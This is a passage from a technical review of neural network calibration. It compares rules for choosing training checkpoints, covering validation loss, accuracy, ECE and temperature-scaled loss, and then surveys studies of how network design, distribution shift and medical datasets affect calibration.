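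Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy avoids this, because inflated confidence doesn't change any answers. But accuracy is a coarse measure, and late in training the checkpoints often differ by only a few examples. With 5,000 validation images, a lead of 0.1 percentage points is five images, so the best of 100 checkpoints may rank first by chance.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest ECE is a poor rule by itself, because it could select one from before the network has learned anything. At that point the network gives every class nearly the same probability, and its ECE is already close to zero.

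The remaining rule, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, is meant to compare checkpoints on refinement error alone. It can choose the wrong one if a single temperature doesn't fully correct a checkpoint's miscalibration, because the remaining calibration error still adds to that checkpoint's loss. The user also has to apply the temperature to the chosen checkpoint, since without it the probabilities may be worse than those of the checkpoint with the lowest ordinary loss.

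Mukhoti and colleagues compared the first three rules on their 50-layer CIFAR-10 network, trained with cross-entropy for 350 epochs. For each rule they kept the checkpoint with the best validation value and measured it on the test set:

| Rule | Epoch | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| Lowest validation loss | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% |
| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% |
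| None (last epoch) | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% |

Stopping on ECE improved calibration, but the network made 48% more mistakes than at the end of training. Stopping on the loss was only a little better. Both rules led to checkpoints from just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150, so neither network benefited from the second cut 100 epochs later.

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that no way of stopping early gives both the best calibration and the best accuracy, which is true of the raw probabilities in this table. But when they applied temperature scaling to the fully trained network, its test cross-entropy fell from 0.41 to 0.20 nats while its error stayed at 4.95%. Temperature scaling after training therefore provided much of the calibration gain from early stopping without reducing accuracy. The rule for choosing a checkpoint mattered less with their version of focal loss,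 where test error ranged from 4.98% to 5.52% and ECE from 0.85% to 1.55%.

### Refinement-based stopping

Berta and colleagues turn the fourth rule into an algorithm:

1. After each epoch, compute the network's logits on the validation set.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest validation cross-entropy, and record that cross-entropy.
3. At the end of the run, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded value.
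4. Divide that checkpoint's logits by its temperature whenever the network makes a prediction.

The second step runs after every epoch, so it has to be fast. Because the loss is convex in the inverse temperature, the algorithm can find the minimum by repeatedly halving an interval, and 30 halvings are enough. Berta and colleagues found that this method was faster than four existing implementations of temperature scaling and gave an equal or lower test loss.

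If a checkpoint gets every validation example right, the best temperature is zero and the recorded loss would be zero too. Mixing the scaled prediction with equal probabilities for all classes, weighted by 1/(N + 1) for N validation examples, prevents this. With 5,000 examples, the mixing changes no probability by more than 0.0002.

In experiments on tabular data, fitting the temperature on four fifths of the validation set and measuring the loss on the rest did no better than using the whole set for both, probably because fitting only one number leaves little room for overfitting. Using the same examples for both will probably cause more overfitting on small validation sets, where cross-validation or a regularised correction may help.

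### A worked case with two Gaussian classes

Berta and colleagues can compute both parts of the loss exactly in their idealised setting, where a linear classifier separates two Gaussian classes. The logit t is Gaussian within each class, and because the class means are opposite, two numbers describe the classifier completely:

- the logit scale s, which is the standard deviation of t within a class
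- the skill a, which is the distance between the two classes' average logits, divided by s

The average logit is sa/2 in the first class and −sa/2 in the second. The classifier makes a mistake when a logit falls on the wrong side of zero, so

error rate = Φ(−a/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds of the first class are the log of the ratio of the two Gaussian densities at t, which simplifies to at/s. With σ for the sigmoid function,

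P(first class | t) = σ(at/s)

The classifier predicts σ(t), so it is calibrated exactly when s = a. If s is larger than a, it is overconfident, and dividing its logits by a temperature of s/a removes all the calibration error. The refinement error and the error rate both depend only on a, and both fall as a increases.

Suppose an early checkpoint in a training run is perfectly calibrated. A later checkpoint separates the classes better, but its logits have grown much more than that improvement justifies, so its predictions are overconfident.

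| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 2 | 2.2 |
| Logit scale | 2 | 6 |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.085 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.356 | 0.472 |
| Best temperature | 1 | 2.73 |
| Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | 0.356 | 0.312 |

The early checkpoint has lower validation loss and ECE, but the later one makes fewer mistakes. Dividing the later checkpoint's logits by 2.73 also makes its probabilities better than the early one's, because it removes 0.160 nats of calibration error from a loss of 0.472 nats. The early checkpoint has no calibration error, so temperature scaling can't improve it.

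The ordinary loss isn't always misleading. If the later checkpoint's logits had been less than about 1.7 times too large, instead of 2.7 times, its loss would have been below 0.356 and every rule except lowest ECE would have selected it.

### Why the two parts reach their minima at different times

Nothing in training forces the logit scale to match the skill. Berta and colleagues show this for logistic regression on the same two-Gaussian data, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights w. Reducing λ lets the weights grow, much as longer training does. They study the limit where the numbers of examples and features go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Xiaoyi Mai, Zhenyu Liao and Romain Couillet described the fitted weights in this limit in 2019, and Berta and colleagues use that result to derive formulas for the scale and skill at every λ.

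In one case there are half as many features as examples, and even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time. Calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different values of λ, and the total loss is lowest between them. Simulations with 2,000 examples closely matched the formulas. Choosing λ by refinement error and then rescaling the weights lowers cross-entropy by 2% in this case, and by up to 25% in others.

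Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error usually reaches its minimum at a stronger penalty than refinement error does, which corresponds to stopping earlier. Berta and colleagues see the same order in image classifiers. When a few informative features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error tends to reach its minimum first. Training past that minimum would make the network worse at telling the classes apart, so the method doesn't always favor longer training.

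The formulas are exact in the limit, but Berta and colleagues find the minima by evaluating the formulas numerically. They have no general theorem about when the two minima must differ.

### Results on images and tables

For their vision experiments, Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of network for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They kept a tenth of the training images for validation and repeated each run ten times. The table shows average test results for an 18-layer network. They applied temperature scaling to every selected checkpoint, so the differences come only from the choice of checkpoint.

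| Chosen by lowest or highest validation | CIFAR-10 loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.161 | 94.6% | 1.015 | 73.2% |
| Brier score | 0.154 | 95.1% | 1.014 | 73.1% |
| Accuracy | 0.155 | 95.1% | 1.001 | 73.1% |
| Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | 0.154 | 95.1% | 0.983 | 73.0% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the checkpoint by any of the alternatives to plain cross-entropy lowered the loss by about 4% and raised accuracy by half a point. On CIFAR-100, the temperature-scaled loss gave clearly the best probabilities, but accuracy was nearly the same under every rule. Results were similar for the larger network. On SVHN, the rules were hard to tell apart. The gains are modest, but they require almost no extra work.

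The Brier score did well on CIFAR-10 because it has an upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes affect it less. Berta and colleagues suggest it for people who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch, although it didn't improve loss on CIFAR-100.

They also trained XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time, and two types of neural network on each of 196 tabular datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They tried 30 random configurations of each method and used the validation data to choose the configuration, the stopping point and the temperature. Choosing by temperature-scaled loss helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, which had at least 1,600 examples for validation. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to show which rule was better.

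Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy often gave a poor cross-entropy on these datasets, even after temperature scaling. Choosing by temperature-scaled loss often gave better accuracy than choosing by ordinary loss, and sometimes better accuracy than choosing by accuracy itself. This last result is plausible if accuracy on a limited validation set is too noisy to identify the best checkpoint reliably.

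### Rankings that reverse after averaging

Like temperature scaling, stochastic weight averaging and ensembling are applied after training. Stochastic weight averaging replaces a network's weights with their average over many checkpoints of one run, while ensembling averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that all three methods can make the worse of two checkpoints the better one. Temperature scaling can change only which checkpoint has the lower loss, because it leaves every answer unchanged, but weight averaging and ensembling can also change which has the lower error rate.

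In one experiment, 18-layer networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 images from labels given by human annotators, whose mistakes provide realistic label noise. In the noisiest set, which uses a wrong label wherever any of three annotators gave one, about 40% of the labels are wrong. A single network's test error was lowest at around epoch 5 and then rose. The error of the weight-averaged network kept falling between epochs 5 and 50, and an ensemble of such networks did best at around epoch 60. Stopping at epoch 5 and averaging afterwards would therefore have ended training much too early.

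Ranjan and colleagues therefore compare two procedures. Naive selection picks the epoch where the plain network is best and then applies the operations. Post-hoc selection applies the operations at every epoch and picks the epoch with the best result. The table shows test error with weight averaging and temperature scaling. FMoW is a dataset of satellite images in 62 classes of land use.

| Dataset | Plain network | Naive selection | Post-hoc selection |
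|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong labels | 28.63% | 27.13% | 24.84% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong labels | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% |
| FMoW | 43.20% | 42.69% | 39.92% |

With clean labels, the procedures perform equally well. With noisy labels, post-hoc selection more than doubles the benefit of averaging. The error rates stay high partly because the test labels are noisy too. On FMoW, naive selection gave a higher test loss (1.627) than using no operation (1.583), while post-hoc selection gave a lower one (1.554).

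Their explanation is that a network keeps learning useful patterns from correctly labelled examples while it memorises the wrong labels. With the noisiest labels, predictions for mislabelled training images flipped from one epoch to the next about twice as often as those for correctly labelled ones. Averaging over epochs tends to cancel out whatever changes between them. In their measurements, the averaged network fitted the correct labels better than the plain network did, and fitted the wrong labels less well. The best temperature also rose as training continued, a sign of growing overconfidence.

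The same reversals affect other choices. On FMoW, a constant learning rate gave the worst networks before the operations but the best after them. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the best network width was about 10 for single networks and about 50 for weight-averaged ensembles. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model, on a set of chat conversations. Post-hoc selection improved its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by more than 1.5 times as much as naive selection did, though results varied widely between runs.

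Much of the advantage in these experiments comes from weight averaging and ensembling, so a user who plans only to fit a temperature shouldn't expect gains this large.

### Ranking a finished run or deciding when to stop

Every comparison so far has ranked the checkpoints of a finished run. But many people stop a run once the validation measure has not improved for some number of epochs, called the patience. The measure then determines when training ends as well as which checkpoint to keep. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in *Don't stop me now*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, and a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

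They crossed three training losses with four validation measures: the same three losses and the metric the user cares about, such as accuracy. For each choice they computed the gap, which is how far the selected checkpoint's test result fell short of the best checkpoint in the run, relative to that best result. They report the 95th percentile, the gap that only one choice in twenty exceeded. For networks trained with cross-entropy and judged by accuracy, with a patience of 20 epochs, the figures were:

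| Validation measure | Tables, full run | Tables, with patience | Images, full run | Images, with patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| C-Loss | 19.3% | 16.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |

A gap of 18.3% means that if the best checkpoint had an accuracy of 60%, the selected one had 49%. C-Loss levels off on confident mistakes, whereas cross-entropy keeps growing. This may be why C-Loss did so much better on images, where very confident mistakes can dominate the cross-entropy. It had no such advantage on tabular data.

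Accuracy was a good measure for ranking the checkpoints of a finished run. But under early stopping with patience, which ends training after a set number of epochs without improvement, it went from the best of the three measures on tabular data to the worst. Accuracy often stays flat for many epochs before it improves again, so this rule can easily stop training too soon. On images, accuracy remained much safer than cross-entropy.

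The first version of the paper reached a different conclusion and advised against choosing by validation accuracy. It tested, on 52 tabular datasets, whether the selected checkpoint was significantly less accurate than the best one. After a full run of cross-entropy training, the difference was not significant in 5.6% of cases when the checkpoint was chosen by cross-entropy, and in 2.6% when it was chosen by accuracy. This test is very hard to pass because the best checkpoint is picked using the test labels, from as many as 20,000 checkpoints. The selected checkpoint can never beat it, and even a tiny shortfall counts as a failure if it is consistent. The size of the gap, which the revised version reports, is more useful for choosing a rule.

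The revised results of Apicella and colleagues fit those of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose network also lost accuracy when they chose the checkpoint by cross-entropy. Berta and colleagues found that accuracy is a poor guide on tabular data, but they measured cross-entropy on the test set, whereas Apicella and colleagues measured accuracy, so the two findings need not conflict.

The results for images still differ. In the experiments of Berta and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint by cross-entropy lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and did not lower it on CIFAR-100. Both effects are far smaller than a gap of 18%. This is partly because an average over ten runs is a poor guide to the worst 5% of runs, and partly because the networks, datasets and training settings differed.

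Apicella and colleagues didn't test ECE or the temperature-scaled loss, so their results neither support nor contradict refinement-based stopping. Berta and colleagues selected from complete runs on the tabular data, so those results don't show how well their rule works with patience-based early stopping. Ranjan and colleagues do recommend stopping on measures computed after the operations, because weight averaging makes the curves much smoother.

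### Which rule for which use

If people will act on the network's probabilities and the deployed system can apply a temperature, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling is a good choice. The evidence for this is strongest with well over 1,000 validation examples. With fewer, it is worth checking whether the temperature-scaled loss and the Brier score are lowest in the same part of the training run.

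If the deployed system has to use the raw probabilities, the ordinary validation loss is the better guide, because inflated confidence will then do harm. In the two-Gaussian case, the early checkpoint is the better choice for such a system despite its higher error rate, unless the predicted class matters more than the probability.

A user who needs only the predicted class can reasonably choose the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy from a completed run. When several checkpoints differ by only a few correctly classified validation examples, the temperature-scaled loss can break the tie. If the budget doesn't allow a complete run, early stopping is safer with a long patience than a short one, because accuracy may rise again after a brief plateau.

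Anyone who plans to average weights or build an ensemble should do so before comparing epochs, especially if the labels are noisy. ECE is useful for checking a checkpoint that already has good accuracy and a low proper loss, but it should not be the only criterion for choosing one.

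## Comparing calibration across network designs and datasets

More accurate image classifiers are not generally worse calibrated. Accurate networks in 2017 were badly overconfident, but many later ones are close to calibrated, and some of the most accurate are underconfident. On new images that resemble the training data, temperature scaling usually leaves both overconfident and underconfident networks with an ECE of about 1% to 3%. On images unlike the training data, confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy, and a temperature fitted beforehand can worsen calibration. A network's design alone is a poor predictor of its calibration on a new dataset.

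### From calibrated to overconfident

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, trained ten kinds of model on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition and two medical tasks, with 4,000 examples in each training set. The reliability diagrams for neural networks followed the diagonal closely, and correction seemed to help slightly on only one of the eight problems. Boosted trees and support vector machines needed correction. For each problem, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes and plotted the best-calibrated one, so the diagrams show that a small network can be calibrated but don't show how common this is.

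Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer residual network from 2016, both trained on CIFAR-100. The old network got 44.9% of the test images wrong, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy. The new one got only 30.6% wrong, and its confidence was far above its accuracy. These two networks differ in almost every respect, so Guo and colleagues also changed one feature at a time:

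| Change | Network | Effect on ECE |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | Residual network, 64 filters per layer | Rises |
| More filters per layer | Residual network, 14 layers | Rises |
| Adding batch normalisation | Convolutional network, 6 layers | Rises |
| More weight decay | Residual network, 110 layers | Falls |

Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to keep training stable, slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, whatever the learning rate. Weight decay penalises large weights. As weight decay increased, ECE kept falling well after accuracy had peaked, so tuning it for accuracy alone will probably leave it too weak for good calibration. Smaller weights tend to give smaller logits, which has much the same effect as a temperature above 1.

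Guo and colleagues changed one feature at a time and retrained, which is a reasonable way to find its effect, so their statement that they "cannot claim causality" seems too modest for the networks they tested. But the effect might differ on other data or with another training recipe. The ECEs were also measured before temperature scaling, which removed most of the calibration error of such networks, so most of the error that depth and width added may have been plain overconfidence.

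### The 2021 comparison of published models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether the trend had continued. They measured the calibration of 180 published models from 16 families, mostly on ImageNet and altered versions of it. Some families were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Others, such as vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them.

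ViT and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate families and among the best calibrated, before and after temperature scaling. BiT, a family of large residual networks, was also well calibrated, but less so than ViT at the same accuracy. So the newest accurate models were better calibrated than the older, less accurate ones.

Within most families, however, the larger and more accurate networks had slightly higher ECEs. The table gives some of the figures. BiT-R50x1 is a small BiT network, and BiT-R101x3 is a larger one.

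| Comparison | Classification error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large ViT | 19.4% and 11.8% | 0.010 and 0.017 |
| BiT-R101x3, short and long pretraining | 23.2% and 17.6% | 0.028 for long, 0.019 for short |
| BiT-R50x1, pretrained on 1.3, 12.8 and 300 million images | Falls with more data | 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 |
| BiT-R101x3, pretrained on the same three sets | Falls with more data | 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 |

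The last two rows give ECEs after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues describe the step from the smallest to the largest pretraining set as a 300-fold increase (it is nearer 230-fold) and conclude that it left ECE essentially unchanged. This is clearly true for the small network, but the larger network's ECE differed by 0.0075 between two of the sets, about as much as ECE differed between the two ViTs. A single difference of 0.007 would be weak evidence for an effect of model size, but the effect appeared in nearly every family. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, a convolutional family pretrained on social media hashtags, where larger models were better on both counts.

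Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major cause of the differences in calibration between families, since neither size nor the amount of pretraining explained them. But the training recipe could also be responsible, because the families came from different teams, which chose their own regularisation, data augmentation and training schedules. Comparing published models therefore shows which is better calibrated on ImageNet, but not whether removing the convolutions from a network would improve its calibration.

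### How much the metric matters

These ECEs are small enough for chance to matter. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 test images and 100 equal-mass bins, so each bin held 400 images. Even in a perfectly calibrated model, the gap between confidence and accuracy would average 0.018 for a bin with confidence 0.7 and about 0.006 for a bin with confidence 0.98. A calibrated model could therefore easily have an ECE around 0.01, as the small ViT did.

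This chance error is also larger for less accurate models, because outcomes are noisiest when the probability of a right answer is near one half. Minderer and colleagues found that it could reverse the apparent effect of accuracy on calibration. Among their temperature-scaled BiT networks, ECE rose almost linearly with classification error at some bin counts and fell almost linearly at others.

The comparison between families is more robust. The models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration were mostly the same across versions of ECE, and the results were similar with cross-entropy and the Brier score.

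Minderer and colleagues also asked which model to use when one is more accurate and another in its family is better calibrated. They assumed that a user can refuse the least confident predictions at a fixed penalty, as when a clinic refers doubtful scans to a doctor. Of the two BiT networks they compared, the more accurate one had a lower total penalty unless the user refused more than about 70% of the predictions. It was 8 percentage points more accurate, and its ECE was 0.009 higher.

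That result favours accuracy partly because of how the comparison is set up. If the user refuses a fixed share of the images, the confidences matter only for how they rank the images, and a uniformly overconfident network can still rank them well. If a clinic instead accepted every diagnosis with a confidence above 0.95, overconfidence would lead it to accept more wrong diagnoses than it expected.

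### A benchmark of 117,702 small networks

Published models are hard to compare because there are few of them and they differ in many ways at once. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by using NATS-Bench, a public collection of small convolutional networks built for studying automatic network design. It contains 6,466 distinct wiring patterns and 32,768 combinations of layer widths, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16-by-16-pixel images. Networks within each of the two groups share a training recipe, so differences between them come from the architecture and from random variation in training.

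Good calibration did not carry over from one dataset to another. Tao and colleagues ranked the wiring patterns by ECE on each dataset and found little correlation between the rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets have similar photographs and differ mainly in their labels. For the 1,000 most accurate patterns, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and the small ImageNet was slightly negative. The rankings of eleven vision transformers also differed between ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets.

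The link between accuracy and calibration depended on the set of networks. Among networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but accuracy and calibration had no clear relationship across all the wiring patterns.

The pattern among the accurate networks may arise because ECE stays close to the error rate once nearly all the confidences are near 1. This is consistent with the figures from Tao and colleagues, whose automatic search for the most accurate network produced one with an error rate of 6.1% and an ECE of 4.2%. It is harder to infer a poor network's confidence from its accuracy, because the network may or may not have fitted its training data.

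Network size had no consistent effect on calibration either. On CIFAR-10, calibration worsened over the first few size groups and then improved. On the small ImageNet, it kept worsening as size increased, and widening the layers raised ECE from 3% to 8%. Guo and colleagues' finding that wider networks are more overconfident thus holds on some datasets but not others.

Temperature scaling changed the rankings almost completely. With 15 bins, the correlation between a network's rank before and after scaling was 0.05. Tao and colleagues correctly conclude that a well-calibrated network need not remain among the best after correction, but noise probably explains part of the result. The correlation between rankings with 15 and with 500 bins was 0.70 before scaling and only 0.09 after, so the corrected networks barely had a stable order. Their ECEs were also about five times as high with 500 bins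 as with 15, as chance would tend to produce when most of the real error has gone. For someone choosing among similar networks who intends to fit a temperature, the remaining differences in calibration may be too small to matter.

### Newer networks that are underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence in more recent models. They compared three newer ImageNet classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs (a residual network, a ViT and a Swin Transformer). The newer models were more accurate but had higher ECEs. Their reliability diagrams lay above the diagonal, which means the models were right more often than their confidence implied.

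| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Once each network has its own temperature, ConvNeXt is both more accurate and better calibrated, as the last column shows. Its extra calibration error therefore came mostly from the scale of its logits. This suggests that the results don't reflect a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration, as Hekler and colleagues claim they do. ConvNeXt is also convolutional, which weakens the case that convolutions themselves cause poor calibration.

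The underconfidence most likely comes from the way people now train these models. Label smoothing is one possible cause. Another is mixup, a common technique that blends two training images and their labels. If a blended image is 70% cat and 30% dog, the target probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so the network trains on many examples where full confidence would be wrong. It may then be underconfident on ordinary photographs too.

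Minderer and colleagues had already seen a case of this in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their main comparisons trained with label smoothing and the only strongly underconfident one. They then trained one design with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, a network trained with some smoothing had the lowest ECE, but after scaling, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated, on clean images and at every level of corruption.

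*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports four training runs of image transformers with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Accuracy exceeded average confidence by 12.7 to 17.7 percentage points. The gap had the same direction in nearly every bin, so the ECE equalled the overall gap to four decimal places. This is consistent with the three techniques causing underconfidence but doesn't prove it, because the runs also included a penalty on a soft-binned ECE and there was no comparison run without the techniques.

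The newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining data and regularisation. The researchers note that separating these causes would take large-scale training experiments. They tested one network per design, so even the claim that newer models are underconfident is based on only three models. Users can easily check their own network by fitting a temperature, which will be below 1 if the network is underconfident.

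### Images unlike the training data

Networks are often used on images that differ from their training images, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner or a camera lens is dirty. Researchers call this distribution shift. It usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence.

To measure this, Minderer and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which applies blur, pixelation and other damage to the ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. Calibration worsened as severity increased, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but usually better calibrated on badly damaged ones, especially after temperature scaling. This makes sense if the damage changes confidence only a little, because the gap between confidence and accuracy then grows less for networks that lose less accuracy. Across shifted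 datasets, accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated.

An underconfident network can look better calibrated as the images get worse. Suppose it is right on 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 77%, and on 60% of badly blurred ones with an average confidence of 58%. The gap between accuracy and confidence shrinks from nine percentage points to two. Fitting a temperature on clean images might then raise the average confidence to 86% on those images and 68% on the blurred ones. This closes the gap on clean images but widens it to eight points on blurred ones.

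Hekler and colleagues observed both effects. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected by the original procedure, the three newer models' ECEs were 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original images, while the older models' ECEs were 0.016 to 0.051 higher. At the two highest severities of ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Hekler and colleagues present the newer models' behaviour as improved robustness, though part of it is better described as two errors cancelling, as Minderer and colleagues had pointed out for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. The newer models' confidence did drift less, however, and after correction they still had lower ECEs than the older models under severe shift.

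The same uncertainty appears with satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on several pretrained models using corrupted images. At the highest level of corruption, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.058 for DOFA-Base and lowered it by 0.057 for Prithvi-v2-300. Ensembles were safer at that level, although the benefit ranged from 0.007 for DOFA-Base to 0.182 for OLMo-Base.

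Artificially damaged images may be a poor model of the changes that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals, tissue stains and camera locations. They trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned several foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of images).

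The fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated than the networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. This doesn't contradict Minderer and colleagues, who compared different amounts of pretraining but didn't include networks without any. The foundation models also differ from the others in more than their starting weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

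Roschewitz and colleagues found two remedies that worked under shift. One is to correct several networks individually and then average them. The other, for a single network, is to add a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the correction. The network has no right answer for these images, so they presumably push the correction towards lower confidence. As one would then expect, calibration often improved on shifted data but worsened on familiar data. A user has to decide which of the two matters more, and can't do so from a single ECE on the original test set.

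### Medical images

ImageNet has a thousand classes and over a million training images, many of them similar to the photographs used for pretraining. Medical datasets often have a few classes and a few thousand images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet models on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasounds, 5,586 chest X-rays, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and the residual network, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets.

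They attribute this to the convolutional networks' bias towards local patterns, which suits scans where the signs of disease are small. That is plausible. All four networks went through the same two-stage fine-tuning, which removes one difference between them, but their pretraining still differed. The breast dataset is also very small. If a fifth of the images went to testing, each of 15 bins would hold about ten, and a calibrated model with confidences near 0.9 would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. The agreement across four datasets is better evidence than the result on any one of them.

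When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error for every network, including the two newer ones. The newer designs had behaved differently on ImageNet, so the researchers conclude that their apparent robustness there came from training on huge amounts of similar data, not from the architecture. Fine-tuning on a small dataset seems to have replaced the earlier underconfidence with the familiar pattern.

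Studies from 2026 don't support a general rule about how accuracy relates to calibration. *MVC-Bench* (2026) calculated the correlation across datasets between accuracy and ECE for medical models that combine images and text. With temperature scaling, the correlation was often negative, so calibration tended to be better where accuracy was higher. With one of the other correction methods, it was consistently positive. Because these correlations are across datasets, they partly reflect which datasets are hard, and they don't show how making a given model more accurate would affect its calibration.

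Networks trained with the same protocol can still differ in several ways that are hard to separate. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) trains six architectures in the same way, but the smallest listed has 28 million parameters and takes images 224 pixels wide, while MedSigLIP-448 has 429 million, takes images twice as wide and began with medical pretraining. The study also trains the small network at the higher resolution to isolate the effect of resolution. Guo and colleagues made controlled changes of this kind in 2017, but such changes remain rare for large models because each one requires another training run.

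Metrics can also disagree about whether a model does worse on data from another hospital. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models for detecting eye disease on an internal and an external dataset. One of the best had an ECE of 0.114 on the internal data and 0.174 on the external data, so it was less well calibrated on the unfamiliar images. But its Brier score was better on the external data (0.152 against 0.186), which suggests that those cases were easier to tell apart. Isotonic regression lowered the two ECEs to 0.072 and 0.142, which are still large enough that a doctor who reads this model's 90% as nine chances in ten could be badly misled at either site.

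## Networks trained on a variational objective

Variational training fits a probability distribution over a network's weights by minimising the variational objective (negative ELBO), which is the expected training loss plus the KL divergence from that distribution to a prior. Lowering this objective brings the distribution closer to the exact Bayesian posterior, but can make predictions worse. The distribution may return to the prior and no longer reflect the data, and even the exact posterior doesn't always predict well. Variational training of large networks can match standard optimisers in accuracy and give better-calibrated probabilities, though much of the calibration gain comes from averaging the predictions of many sampled networks.

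### What the objective measures

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior p(w), which assigns a plausibility to every setting of the weights w before anyone looks at the training data D. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the training labels. The denominator p(D), called the marginal likelihood or evidence, is the average of that probability over the prior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so variational training replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w). The usual choice, the mean-field approximation, gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Training then adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each Gaussian.

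Substituting Bayes' theorem into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(q‖posterior) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w | D)]

= E_q[−ln p(D | w)] + KL(q‖prior) + ln p(D)

The first two terms on the last line are the variational objective, and the third doesn't depend on q. For a fixed model and dataset, lowering the objective by one nat therefore lowers the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior by one nat. Since that divergence can't be negative, the objective never falls below −ln p(D), which is why the negative of the objective is called the evidence lower bound. The earlier guarantees about classification error don't apply here, because they concern the KL divergence between class probabilities, and this one is between distributions over weights.

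To make a prediction, the user draws several sets of weights from q and averages their class probabilities. The data term of the objective averages their losses instead. Suppose one draw gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average loss is 1.20 nats, but the averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. Two draws that both give 0.3 also have an average loss of 1.20, but averaging their predictions leaves the loss unchanged. The data term doesn't distinguish between these cases. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, point out that the marginal likelihood has the same limitation, so neither quantity rewards the diversity among draws that makes averaging useful.

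### A total that falls while the data loss rises

Consider a hypothetical network with 500 weights and 1,000 training examples in two classes. Each weight has a standard normal prior. If q gives a weight the mean m and standard deviation s, that weight adds

½(m² + s² − 1) − ln s

to the KL term. The smaller s is, the more precisely q specifies the weight and the more the weight costs. In the first two rows of the table, every mean is 0.5 or −0.5. In the last row, every weight has returned to its prior, and I assume that the network then predicts about one half for every input.

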